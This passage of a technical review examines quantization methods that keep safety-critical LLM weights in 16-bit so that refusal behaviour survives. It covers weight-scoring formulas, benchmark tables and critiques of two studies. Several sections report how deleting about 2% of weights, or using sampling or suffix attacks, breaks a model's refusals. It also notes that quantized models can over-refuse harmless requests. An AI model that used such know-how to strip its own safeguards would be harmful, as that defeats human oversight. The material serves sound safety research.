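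| Score used to choose exempt weights | 2-bit | 3-bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the weight | 32.98 | 59.79 |
| Gradient with its sign, summed over examples | 34.23 | 61.74 |
| Squared gradient | 41.80 | 62.20 |
| Absolute gradient | 42.70 | 62.09 |
| Rounding score | 47.75 | 63.22 |
| Weight times gradient (SNIP) | 47.86 | 63.25 |
| All three factors | 49.19 | 63.90 |

SNIP and the rounding score perform almost equally well, which seems to contradict the four-weight example. This is probably because most weights in a real model lie close to zero, and zero is always on the grid. Rounding many of them is therefore the same, or nearly the same, as deleting them, especially at 2 bits, where the grid has only four values. The two scores should differ more at 4 bits, where only about one in six weights rounds to zero if the weights in a group of 128 follow a bell curve. Xiao and colleagues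 compared the scores only at 2 and 3 bits and only on exam questions, so it remains unclear which is better for protecting refusal at 4 bits.

The small differences in the 3-bit column may be due to chance. In the main experiments, the three-factor score averaged 63.28% at 3 bits and varied by about 0.4 points between runs, which puts it level with SNIP. Its lead at 2 bits is more convincing.

The same work supports scoring weights on the behaviour an engineer wants to keep. On the humanities part of MMLU, a 2-bit model reached 48.0% when its weights were scored using humanities questions, 37.6% using science questions and 31.2% using Wikipedia text. At 3 bits, the gap between humanities questions and Wikipedia text was under 4 points. Some of the gain came from GPTQ, which used the same text to make its own adjustments, rather than from the exemptions.

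### Wanda and the squared gradient

Wanda scores a weight without a gradient. If x stands for the inputs that the weight multiplies, deleting the weight changes the layer's output by w·x at each token. Over a whole sample, the size of that change is

score = |w| · ‖x‖

where ‖x‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. For safety scores, Wei and colleagues include only the tokens of the refusal and leave out those of the request. The result is exact for the deletion of one weight, but it describes the output of one layer and not the final reply. A weight can change its layer's output a great deal without affecting whether the model refuses. In the example, with inputs of 1, 10, 1 and 1, Wanda ranks 1.40 first, although that weight has the smallest gradient.

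For a single token, the gradient of a weight equals its input times the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The four example weights all feed the same output, so their gradients at any one token are in the ratio 1 : 10 : 1 : 1. Gradients of 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 can arise only over several tokens, for instance if the large input to the weight −0.11 occurs mostly at tokens where this output hardly affects the refusal. Wanda does not measure how much the output affects the refusal at each token.

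Wanda also separates refusal from other behaviour only coarsely. The size of a weight is the same whatever text the model reads, so only the norms differ between refusal data and general data, and there is one norm per input. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights but only 4,096 norms, whereas SNIP uses a separate gradient for every weight. In early trials, Wei and colleagues found SNIP worked slightly better than Wanda and used it for their main results. Wanda takes less time and memory because it doesn't need gradients. Xiao and colleagues needed 2.8 hours and 93 GB of GPU memory to collect gradients for a model with 7 billion weights, although they note that further engineering could reduce the memory.

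Al Hakim and colleagues use the squared gradient, averaged over N examples:

I(w) = (1/N) · Σ gⱼ²

A weight's score approximates that weight's entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Using only the diagonal gives one number per weight but ignores interactions between pairs of weights.

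The Fisher value I(w) relates to the Taylor expansion through the curvature term. If the model already writes the target replies readily, the gradients from different examples tend to cancel, so the average of g·d is small. Curvature then accounts for most of the damage, and I(w) is an estimate of h, so the expected damage from rounding would be about ½ · I(w) · (Q(w) − w)². Al Hakim and colleagues rank weights by I(w) without the rounding error. That is defensible within one group of weights, since they share a step and where each one falls between two grid values is close to random. It is less defensible across the model, because steps differ between groups. The score also doesn't account for AWQ, the method they mostly combine it with, which reduces the effect of rounding in salient channels.

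In the example, the squared gradients are 25, 1, 0.25 and 0.01, so this score ranks 0.03 first, as the rounding score does. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the squared-gradient score did about 6 points worse than either SNIP or the rounding score at 2 bits and 1 point worse at 3 bits.

### Separating refusal from general ability

Many weights that matter for refusals matter for all writing. Wei and colleagues separate the two groups with a set difference. In each row of each matrix, they list the top q% of weights by SNIP score on refusal data and the top p% on ordinary instructions from which they have filtered out safety-related examples. They keep the weights that appear in the first list but not the second:

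S(p, q) = S_safe(q) − S_general(p)

In Llama-2-7B-chat, setting both percentages to 5 left 2.41% of the weights. So about half of the top 5% for refusal were also in the top 5% for general ability, compared with the one in twenty expected by chance. Deleting that 2.41% raised the attack success rate on plainly worded requests to 92%.

The set difference was essential to that result. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, the model lost its safety completely, but its average accuracy on six general tasks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would average about 0.38, because three of the tasks offer two answers and three offer four. A model that has lost nearly all its abilities reveals little about refusal when it fails to refuse. With the set difference, accuracy fell only to 0.51. The damage to general ability was still not trivial,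 since that drop is about a third of the model's original margin over guessing.

The measured size of the safety-critical region depends on the test, so the usual summary of this work, that the region makes up about 3% of the model, needs some care. Wei and colleagues tried values of p and q from 0.1 to 90 and found that those between 3 and 9 worked best. They measured the region as the share of weights they had to delete to break refusal of plain requests. In the 13B model, deleting 1.72% was enough to reach an attack success rate of 96% on these requests. In the 7B model, deleting a smaller set of 0.86% left accuracy at 0.58 and the attack success rate on plain requests at only 6%, but the rate was 97% when the request ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of characters optimised to defeat refusal. These results show no natural boundary between safety-critical weights and the rest.

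Al Hakim and colleagues subtract instead of excluding. Their safety score is

SafeScore(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_gen(w)

where I_safe comes from AdvBench, I_gen from a set of ordinary instructions and answers called Dolly, and β sets how heavily general importance counts against a weight. They mostly use β = 1. The fairness score they add to it has the same form and uses pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

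Subtraction can produce odd rankings. Suppose the gradients of the four example weights on general data are 6, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Their squares are 36, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, so with β = 1 the safety scores are −11, 0.96, −0.11 and 0. The weight 0.03 now ranks last, even though refusal depends on it most. The weight 1.40 ranks second despite having little effect on either kind of text.

Squared gradients also depend on how predictable the text is. A refusal that the model writes readily produces small gradients, while an answer written by someone else usually produces larger ones. The formula doesn't put its terms on a common scale, so whichever dataset produces the largest gradients could determine most of the ranking. Al Hakim and colleagues found that changing β from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference to their results, but they kept at least a fifth of the weights in 16-bit, and the exact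 order matters less when so many are exempt.

Either method may also be unsuited to protecting refusal, for a more basic reason. Wei and colleagues wanted to break refusal without breaking the model, so they had good reason to leave out weights that serve both refusal and ordinary writing. But refusal still depends on those shared weights, so rounding them can harm the behavior an engineer wants to preserve. Discounting them makes sense if the quantizer already protects them, as AWQ partly does by scaling salient channels, but plain rounding gives them no such protection.

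### Where the high-scoring weights are

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, propose another score, Expected Safety Impact (ESI), which estimates how much each parameter affects a model's safety. By this score, many of the safety-critical weights in dense models, which use all their weights for every token, are in the value matrices and in the MLPs of the middle layers. (A value matrix is the part of attention that determines what information one token passes to others.) In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of a layer's many alternative MLPs, called experts, the safety-critical weights shift towards the MLPs of the late layers.

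Qi and colleagues tested the score by training models, not by compressing them. Updating 1% of the weights for 100 iterations cut the attack success rates of unaligned models by over 50%. In a second test, they fine-tuned safe models on ordinary instructions for 1,000 iterations while preventing changes that would disrupt the safety-critical weights, and safety fell by no more than 1%. The second test is closer to exemption, since the chosen weights stay intact while others change. Its result is also better than the one Wei and colleagues got by freezing weights during fine-tuning, although the models and methods differ.

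Other work also points to the MLPs. Zong and colleagues found that these layers carried over more refusals than attention. Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights for refusal in each matrix with the top 5% for general ability, and found less overlap in the MLPs than in attention. The mixed recipe Kaya tested gave extra bits to the value matrices and part of the MLPs, but only in every third layer through the middle of the model. If the ESI results for dense models are correct, that recipe left many of the relevant weights at 4 bits, which may be one reason it didn't help Qwen.

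If safety-critical weights cluster in a few matrices, an engineer could keep those matrices in higher precision and avoid storing scattered 16-bit weights. ESI's results only partly support this, because even if "many" of the weights are in those matrices, a large share could be elsewhere. Gradient-based scores can also miss important weights in mixture-of-experts models. If no token in the refusal data passes through an expert, every weight in that expert has a gradient of zero and therefore a score of zero, even if other harmful requests would use it.

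Activity is a poor substitute for these scores. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat. About half the heads could distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most accurate heads weakened refusal less than deleting weights chosen by SNIP and the set difference, for the same loss of general ability. Much of the model evidently carries information about harm that refusal doesn't depend on. This is a reason for caution about Kadadekar's safety-associated neurons, which are also defined by activity.

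### Choices that change the ranking

Both Wei and colleagues and Al Hakim and colleagues computed their scores from 128 examples. Xiao and colleagues varied the number and found little effect, with 3-bit accuracy of 63.2%, 63.7% and 63.3% for 48, 179 and 360 exam questions. But their questions came with worked examples, so even the smallest set contained about 33,000 tokens, compared with about 22,000 in 128 of Wei and colleagues' full refusals, including the requests. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the same weights were selected, since different selections might work equally well.

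**Ranking within a row or over the whole model.** Suppose a second row of four weights has SNIP scores exactly a tenth of those in the first table, and two of the eight weights can stay in 16-bit. Ranking within rows selects the top weight from each. Ranking all eight together selects 0.42 and 0.03 from the first row and leaves the second unprotected. Wanda scores should be ranked within rows, because each measures a change in one layer's output and the outputs of different layers aren't comparable. SNIP scores all measure a change in the same loss, so ranking them over the whole model is reasonable. Wei and colleagues nonetheless rank within rows, which spreads the chosen weights fairly evenly through the model. Their method therefore couldn't have revealed a concentration in the middle layers like the one Qi and colleagues report.

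**Signed or absolute scores.** The four example gradients are all positive, and the rounding errors are −0.03, −0.09, −0.02 and 0. Their products are zero or negative, so rounding lowers the loss by 0.25 in total and makes the refusal more likely. The absolute rounding score would still rank the weight 0.03 first, and exempting that weight would lose 0.15 of the improvement. With a signed score, g·(Q(w) − w), all four weights would be rounded.

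Signed scores can cancel out when averaged over examples. A weight with a gradient of +5 on one refusal and −5 on another averages to zero. Xiao and colleagues say this is why the signed gradient did much worse than the absolute one with 2 bits, at 34.2% against 42.7%. Their test isn't decisive for the signed rounding score, though, because it ranked weights by the gradient alone, and a positive gradient is harmful only if rounding increases the weight.

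The loss is computed on a reply, and the choice of reply may matter more than the scoring formula. Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat 420 AdvBench requests and used its refusals as the target text. They got similar results whether they computed the loss on the full refusal or only on its opening judgement ("I am sorry").

Al Hakim and colleagues use the same kind of loss, cross-entropy, on AdvBench, but don't specify the text of the replies. AdvBench pairs each request with a compliant opening that attackers try to make a model produce, typically beginning "Sure, here is", and contains no refusals. The description of the method mentions no step for generating refusals, so the compliant openings seem more likely to be the target text. If so, these scores don't come from refusal data in the usual sense.

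The two targets differ less than they seem to at the point where the model either refuses or complies. This point can be modeled as a choice between two tokens, with probability p of refusing. Making one token more likely makes the other less likely, so the gradients for the two targets have opposite signs. Their sizes are proportional to 1 − p for the refusal and p for the compliant opening. Squaring removes the sign, and the sizes differ by the same factor for every weight, so both targets rank the weights identically for any single request.

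Over many requests, the two targets can rank weights differently. Suppose the model refuses one request with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.6. With refusals as the target, the factors are 0.01 and 0.4, and after squaring the second request counts 1,600 times as much as the first. With compliant openings as the target, the factors are 0.99 and 0.6, and the first request counts nearly three times as much as the second. Refusal targets therefore favour the weights behind less certain refusals, which rounding is most likely to overturn, while compliant targets put more emphasis on refusals that would probably survive rounding anyway.

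The two targets also differ in every token after the first, because a refusal goes on to apologise and a compliant opening goes on to introduce the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) scored weights on compliance. They computed signed SNIP scores on full harmful answers from jailbroken models and excluded weights important to benign tasks. Deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The models also began to refuse too much, so Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal.

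Keeping weights like those in 16-bit would preserve the model's ability to comply with harmful requests. The risk is smaller with AdvBench's openings because they are only a sentence long, and subtracting the scores computed on Dolly's helpful answers should remove some weights that support compliance in general. But an absolute or squared score can't separate the weights that support a compliant reply from those that suppress it, so the list would probably contain both.

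## Does keeping the top-scoring weights in 16-bit preserve refusal?

Two studies have tested exemption directly, and in both, the protected models were usually about as safe as the originals or safer. One study kept 60% of the weights in 16-bit, and the other probably did too. Neither measured refusal after keeping the same number of weights chosen at random or for their importance to ordinary text, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing weights by their refusal scores and how much from quantizing less of the model. The largest improvement, on Korean and Arabic prompts, is too large for exemption to explain.

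Few other researchers have tested this. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, suggests keeping neurons tied to refusal in higher precision but leaves the idea for future work.

### Q-resafe without retraining

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to repair a quantized model by retraining its safety-critical weights. In one experiment they skipped the retraining. They computed SNIP scores on the original model, kept the top-scoring weights in 16-bit, quantized the others to 4 bits and compared the result with ordinary AWQ. They don't say what fraction of the weights they kept in 16-bit for this experiment, but their default is 0.6, so the model they call "4-bit" probably had 60% of its weights in 16-bit.

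They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with an attack that only changes how the model picks its next token. Besides the temperature, they varied two limits on the choice of token. Top-k restricts the model to the k most likely tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

| Sampling setting | Llama, 16-bit | Llama, AWQ | Llama, protected | Gemma, 16-bit | Gemma, AWQ | Gemma, protected |
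| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 15.2 | 9.8 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 25.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 26.4 | 9.6 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.4 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5 | 35.5 | 23.8 | 10.1 | 16.6 | 10.9 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 17.9 | 11.1 |

AWQ raised the rate in every setting, by an average of 11.8 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma. With the top-scoring weights kept in 16-bit, the average rise was 0.4 points for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. Taken at face value, these averages imply that the exemption prevented at least 90% of the rise in both models.

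The protected build's rates were within 0.3 points of the original Llama's at both top-k 500 and top-k 200, which is surprisingly close for such a noisy test. These two settings should give almost identical results, because a token outside the 200 most likely ones is rarely picked. Yet the original model's rate was 26.1% under one and 18.2% under the other, which suggests that results vary a good deal from run to run. Reusing the same random seeds might explain the close match, but Chen and colleagues don't mention seeds, repeated runs or the number of requests in this test. The match therefore shouldn't count for much, though the gap between AWQ and the protected build is large and appears under all twelve combinations of model and setting.

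Under the sampling attack with top-p at 0.7, the original Llama complied with 25.1% of requests and the AWQ version with 42.4%, a rise of 17.3 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the 42.4% appears beside a baseline of 0.3% for the original Llama, which makes the rise look like 42 points. That baseline comes from a different test, which used harmful requests under Llama's default sampling.

Sampling may not be the only difference between the tests. Llama's default top-p is 0.6, and raising it to 0.7 seems too small a change to increase the original model's rate from 0.3% to 25.1%. An appendix describes a version of the attack that generates 49 replies to each request under different settings and uses GPT-4 to pick the highest-scoring one. The table reports the settings separately, so it isn't clear how its results relate to that version.

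Chen and colleagues understate the damage in their summary of the experiment. They say AWQ's increase is "up to" 7.3 points for Llama and 5.8 for Gemma, but those are the increases at temperature 0.95. The largest in the table are 17.3 and 7.5. Their figures for the protected builds, 0.8 and 0.4, come from the same row, and the largest for those builds are 1.3 and 0.8.

General ability changed little. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 ordinary questions with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama won 71.4% of comparisons in 16-bit, 69.4% with AWQ and 69.6% with protection. Gemma won 66.5%, 65.4% and 66.4%. The margin of error is about 3 points either way, so none of the differences means much. (Another table in the paper swaps AWQ's 4-bit and 8-bit scores for Llama.) If protection restored refusal without restoring general ability, that would suggest the chosen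 weights were specific to refusal, but these scores are too imprecise to show whether this happened.

It is also unclear how closely the chosen weights were tied to refusal. Chen and colleagues don't say which data they used to score the weights for this experiment. In a different experiment, they describe using Alpaca-cleaned, an instruction dataset with both harmful and harmless examples, to identify safety-critical weights. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they don't exclude weights that rank high on general data. The top 60% of weights by plain SNIP score would probably include most of those that matter for ordinary writing, whatever data was used to score them.

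### Critical Weight Protection

Al Hakim and colleagues tested exemption on more models and more kinds of prompt, using a method they call Critical Weight Protection. For Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, they added each weight's safety score to its fairness score, kept the top-scoring 60% of weights in 16-bit and quantized the rest with AWQ.

They measured refusal with three collections of harmful prompts:

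- Do-Not-Answer has 939 English instructions that a model should refuse. They ran it three times, and a small trained classifier judged the replies.
- HEx-PHI has 300 harmful prompts. The model answered each one under 49 sampling settings, a scoring model picked the worst reply, and a classifier decided whether that reply was harmful.
- MultiJail has 315 unsafe prompts in each language. They ran it three times in English, Korean and Arabic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid.

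In the table, lower is better for the first two columns of results and higher is better for the rest. All figures are percentages.

| Model and build | Do-Not-Answer, ASR | HEx-PHI, ASR | English, safe | Korean, safe | Arabic, safe | AlpacaEval, wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, 16-bit | 5.4 | 9.3 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Gemma, AWQ | 8.0 | 8.7 | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 | 59.1 |
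| Gemma, protected | 6.6 | 9.3 | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama, 16-bit | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama, AWQ | 6.0 | 9.0 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 | 72.1 |
| Llama, protected | 4.3 | 7.3 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, 16-bit | 3.2 | 12.7 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, AWQ | 3.6 | 14.0 | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen, protected | 3.3 | 10.0 | 88.6 | 90.1 | 89.1 | 75.0 |

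In English, AWQ barely weakened refusal, so there was almost nothing to protect against. On the 300 HEx-PHI prompts, the AWQ builds of Gemma and Llama each gave two fewer harmful replies than the originals, and Qwen's gave four more. Protecting the top-scoring weights in the AWQ builds changed the number of harmful replies from 26 to 28 for Gemma, from 27 to 22 for Llama and from 42 to 30 for Qwen. Even Qwen's drop of 12 could be chance.

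The clearest case of damage and repair in English is Gemma on Do-Not-Answer. The original gave about 51 harmful replies per run, the AWQ build 75 and the protected build 62, so protection undid a little over half of the loss. The AWQ build's total typically varied by about 10 from run to run, so the evidence for the damage is fairly convincing, but the evidence for the repair is weaker. With Llama, the AWQ build gave 56 harmful replies, almost the same as the original's 57, but the protected build gave only 40. AWQ had left almost no lost refusals for protection to restore, so something else must have lowered the total.

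The two studies got different results for Gemma-7B-Instruct, though both quantized it to 4 bits with AWQ and then varied the sampling. Chen and colleagues found that AWQ raised the attack success rate by 5.7 to 7.5 points, depending on the setting. Al Hakim and colleagues found that it lowered the rate by 0.7 points on HEx-PHI, where they counted the most harmful of 49 replies. The prompts and judges differed, so both results could be right, but 4-bit AWQ evidently doesn't have one fixed effect on this model that exempting weights could reverse.

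Al Hakim and colleagues also tried their method with GPTQ on Qwen. Protection reduced the harmful replies on HEx-PHI from 45 to 41, compared with 38 for the original model. On SafetyBench, which has 11,434 multiple-choice questions about safety, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 78.1% under GPTQ and was 80.7% with protection. With so many questions, both the loss and the recovery are real. But choosing the right answer about safety isn't the same as refusing a request. Protection also didn't help Llama on the same questions under AWQ, where accuracy was 75.9% without protection and 75.7% with it, compared with 76.5% for the original model.

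Quantization normally leaves a model's answers unchanged or slightly worse, but on AlpacaEval the AWQ builds of Llama and Qwen had win rates over 5 points higher than the originals, and protected Llama's was 7.6 points higher. Gains that large on 805 questions are unlikely to be chance. Like the rise in quality that Kadadekar found in one small Llama model, they suggest that something besides the weights changed between the 16-bit runs and the others, such as the software, prompt format or reply length. Any such change could also affect refusal.

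### The Korean and Arabic results

Protected Llama gave safe answers to 66.1% of Korean prompts, compared with 15.2% for the original model and 9.6% for the AWQ build. The corresponding figures for Arabic were 89.1%, 31.9% and 24.7%. Al Hakim and colleagues present the Korean and Arabic gains as their most pronounced and don't explain them.

Keeping every weight in 16-bit would reproduce the original model, which gave 15.2% safe answers in Korean. Restoring weights can therefore explain a recovery from 9.6% to about 15%, but not the other 51 points. Those points must come from the weights that stayed in 4-bit, or from a difference in how the researchers ran or judged the models.

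Most of the original Llama's Korean replies were neither safe nor unsafe. The judge marked them invalid, meaning that they didn't form natural sentences or had nothing to do with the request. Al Hakim and colleagues published the full breakdown for the original and AWQ models but only the safe share for the protected one:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
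| Korean, 16-bit | 15.2% | 26.3% | 58.1% |
| Korean, AWQ | 9.6% | 22.4% | 67.6% |
| Korean, protected | 66.1% | 33.9% combined | 33.9% combined |
| Arabic, 16-bit | 31.9% | 21.4% | 46.0% |
| Arabic, AWQ | 24.7% | 11.1% | 63.8% |
| Arabic, protected | 89.1% | 10.9% combined | 10.9% combined |

AWQ reduced Llama's share of unsafe replies by 3.9 points in Korean and 10.3 points in Arabic. The share of safe replies also fell, because many more replies were invalid. That drop mostly reflects a loss of the ability to write Korean and Arabic rather than a loss of safety, so refusal scores would be an odd way to choose which weights to protect.

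The increase under protection must also come largely from replies that used to be invalid. Even if protection had made every unsafe Korean reply from the AWQ build safe, the safe share would have risen only from 9.6% to 32%. The other 34 points of the increase must have come from invalid replies. The same calculation for Arabic gives 53 points.

The judge's instructions count any reply without unsafe content as safe, even if it isn't a refusal. A model that started writing intelligible Korean could therefore move many replies from invalid to safe without getting any better at recognising harm. It could even give more harmful answers than before. If all the Korean replies from protected Llama that weren't rated safe were unsafe, its unsafe share would be 33.9%, compared with 26.3% for the original. In Arabic, at most 10.9% of the protected model's replies were unsafe, so it was certainly less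 harmful than the original, but the AWQ build's unsafe share was already about as low, at 11.1%.

Better writing doesn't resolve the puzzle, because exemption can't make a model more fluent than the original either. The original's results suggest a problem with the set-up. Its share of invalid Korean replies had a standard deviation of 13.2 percentage points across the three runs, compared with 0.3 for the original Qwen. If each reply varied independently, the standard deviation for 315 prompts would be below 3 points. Something must have affected many replies in the same run together, and it may have affected the protected build differently.

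Other researchers' results also suggest that the original Llama can write better than this. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) notes that Llama models don't officially support Arabic, which might explain some invalid replies, but that they can still hold a conversation in it. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested the original Llama-3.1-8B on plainly worded harmful requests, with the model always choosing the most likely next token. GPT-4o judged the replies using the same three labels. In Korean, 42.5% of the replies to 200 HarmBench requests were unsafe, as were 19.4% of the replies to 520 AdvBench requests. In Arabic, the figures were 19.0% and 4.2%.

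Replies must be intelligible to count as unsafe, so the 42.5% of Korean HarmBench replies that were unsafe set a minimum for the intelligible share. In Al Hakim and colleagues' test, safe and unsafe Korean replies together came to only 41.6%. The comparison is loose because the prompts differ and Atil and colleagues don't report invalid replies. Still, random sampling may have damaged the Korean of the 16-bit and AWQ models, and the protected model may have run with different settings. The published description doesn't show that the settings differed, but the raw replies would probably settle the question quickly.

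A model that over-refused, rejecting nearly everything in Korean and Arabic, would also score well. Neither study tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in any language. The high AlpacaEval scores make it unlikely that protected Llama generally refused ordinary English questions, since a refusal would usually lose the comparison. But we can't infer from those scores how it handled Korean and Arabic, or an innocent question about how to kill a process on a computer. Over-refusal is a realistic possibility because in Kaya's tests, 4-bit rounding alone made a smaller Llama model refuse more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

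About 40% of the weights were still in 4-bit, and their rounding errors could make the model refuse more than the original. Suppose the errors in four groups of weights change the rate of harmful replies by +6, +3, −4 and −3 points. Quantizing all four groups raises the rate by 2 points. Exempting the first two leaves only the −4 and −3, so the rate falls 7 points below the original's. Exempting the last two instead would put it 9 points above. Either could happen, because the scores don't measure the direction of each error.

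This could account for the modest gains in English, where protected Llama gave 7 points more safe answers on MultiJail than the original. Kaya found shifts of about 6 and 10 points from ordinary 4-bit rounding, and even doubling the error moved the rate by only 18 points. A rise of 51 or 57 points is much larger. Refusals in Korean may be easier to change, since Kaya cites a 2026 comparison by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit error broke the original model's weakest refusals. But that wouldn't explain how the invalid replies became intelligible.

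All three protected models gave more safe answers than their originals in both Korean and Arabic. If the remaining rounding error were responsible, I would expect some of the six results to go the other way, so a shared cause in the set-up seems more likely to me. Protected Llama and protected Qwen also have exactly the same Arabic score, 89.101% (842 of 945 replies), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Until someone explains these results, the Korean and Arabic figures for Llama shouldn't count as evidence that exemption preserves refusal.

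### What would a random selection have done?

Keeping 60% of the weights in 16-bit should reduce the damage however they are chosen. If each weight's rounding error contributes independently to the change in refusal, keeping a random 60% in 16-bit would remove about 60% of that change on average. In Chen and colleagues' test, this would reduce AWQ's average increase from 11.8 points to 4.7 for Llama and from 6.2 to 2.5 for Gemma. The actual increases with the weights SNIP selected were 0.4 and 0.6. By this rough estimate, SNIP did better than random selection, which is the best evidence in either study that the choice of weights mattered.

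Keeping the top-scoring weights in 16-bit could preserve refusal even if those weights aren't especially important to it. SNIP favours large weights, and exempting those can shrink the rounding step for neighbouring weights, which helps everything the model does, not only refusal. Choosing weights by size, or by SNIP scores from ordinary text, might have worked just as well.

Chen and colleagues present an experiment as evidence that they can identify safety-critical weights, but it tests retraining. The attack success rate was 42.2% when they retrained none of the weights, 1.8% when they retrained the top 60%, and 1.6% when they retrained all of them. This shows that retraining more weights helps, though retraining more than 60% added little. They didn't retrain a random 60% for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether it mattered which weights they chose.

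Al Hakim and colleagues compared their selection with an equal number of weights chosen by SNIP, but this isn't a control, because SNIP was also used to find safety-critical weights. Their fairness experiment came closer to a control. They reversed the fairness score to favour weights important to general text and unimportant to fairness, then protected the top 60% of Gemma's weights by that ranking. On StereoSet, a test of whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, the combined score for language ability and fairness was 66.8 for the original model, 66.0 with AWQ and 64.9 with the reversed protection. They conclude that protecting generally important weights harms fairness. The evidence is thin, because the difference from AWQ is only about 22 more stereotyped choices among 2,122 items. They didn't repeat the test with the safety score or measure refusal.

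They also never protected weights by the safety score alone. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so the protected weights could mostly be the ones that matter for stereotypes. If so, any improvement in refusal would have little to do with AdvBench.

Related work often uses a random selection of weights as a control. Qi and colleagues drew one evenly from the whole model when they compared scores for finding safety-critical weights. That isn't quite a fair comparison for exemption, because the random weights will differ from the selected ones in size and location. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a study of why models tend to agree with their users, describes a stricter control. After choosing 1,000 weights to prune, the researchers divided each matrix's weights into ten groups by size. From the remaining weights in each group, they then randomly drew as many as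 they had chosen from that group. If the chosen and random sets have different effects, size and location can't easily explain the difference.

An engineer could test exemption in the same way, by building one model that protects the top-scoring weights, several that protect matched random sets, and one that protects an equal number of weights chosen using general data. The engineer should run these models and the original in the same software, with the same sampling settings, on both harmful and harmless requests, and count refusals, harmful answers and unintelligible replies separately.

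Comparisons with a random control set work poorly when 60% of the weights are protected. The remaining 40% are too few to form a control set of the same size. Drawing the control set from all the weights avoids that problem, but about 60% of it would then also be on the protected list, so the two builds would keep many of the same weights in 16-bit. Even a perfect refusal score could show only a small advantage over random selection, so a useful test needs to protect a much smaller fraction of the weights.

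## How few weights can be protected, and what does that cost?

The two studies that directly tested exemption kept at least 20% of the weights in 16-bit wherever they reported the share, and their main results come from keeping 60%. At 60%, a protected model uses more memory than an ordinary 8-bit version. In the one study that tried both, 8-bit versions mostly stayed close to the original without any refusal scores. Exempting 1% of the weights would add little to the size of a 4-bit model, but neither study measured its effect on refusal.

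### Storage

If a share k of the weights stays in 16-bit and the rest go to 4-bit, the average storage is

16k + 4(1 − k) = 4 + 12k bits per weight

so each 1% of exempt weights adds 0.12 bits. The software also has to know which weights are exempt. One way is a map with a single bit for every weight in the model, which brings the total to 5 + 12k. The other is a list of the exempt weights and their positions. In SpQR, the 2023 method that exempts individual weights, Dettmers and colleagues store a 16-bit value and a 16-bit column number for each exempt weight, plus one 32-bit counter per row. That comes to just over 32 bits per exempt weight. They also leave a low-bit copy of each exempt weight in the main matrix, because a matrix without gaps is simpler for a GPU to read. With a 4-bit main matrix, the total is therefore about 4 + 32k.

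For a model with 8 billion weights, the average number of bits per weight is also the size in gigabytes:

| Share kept in 16-bit | Before positions | With a one-bit map | With a SpQR-style list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 11.2 GB | 12.2 GB | 23.2 GB |
| 40% | 8.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 16.8 GB |
| 20% | 6.4 GB | 7.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| 3% | 4.36 GB | 5.36 GB | 4.96 GB |
| 1% | 4.12 GB | 5.12 GB | 4.32 GB |

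The same model takes 16 GB in FP16, 8 GB in plain 8-bit and 4 GB in plain 4-bit. All these figures leave out the group scales and any parts of the model that the quantizer skips. A list takes less space than a map when fewer than 5% of the weights are exempt. With 40% or 60% exempt, a list would make the compressed model larger than the original. Compressing the map helps only when few weights are exempt. In theory, the map could shrink to about 0.08 bits per weight at 1% and 0.72 at 20%, but at 60% it would still take 0.97.

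Keeping a share k of the weights in 16 bits and the rest in 4 takes an average of 4 + 12k bits per weight. This takes more memory than storing every weight in 8 bits if k is above one third. Marking the exempt weights with a map of one bit per weight lowers that limit to a quarter, and using SpQR's list instead lowers it to an eighth. Of the shares that Al Hakim and colleagues tested (60%, 40% and 20%), only 20% is below the first two limits, and none is below the limit with SpQR's list.

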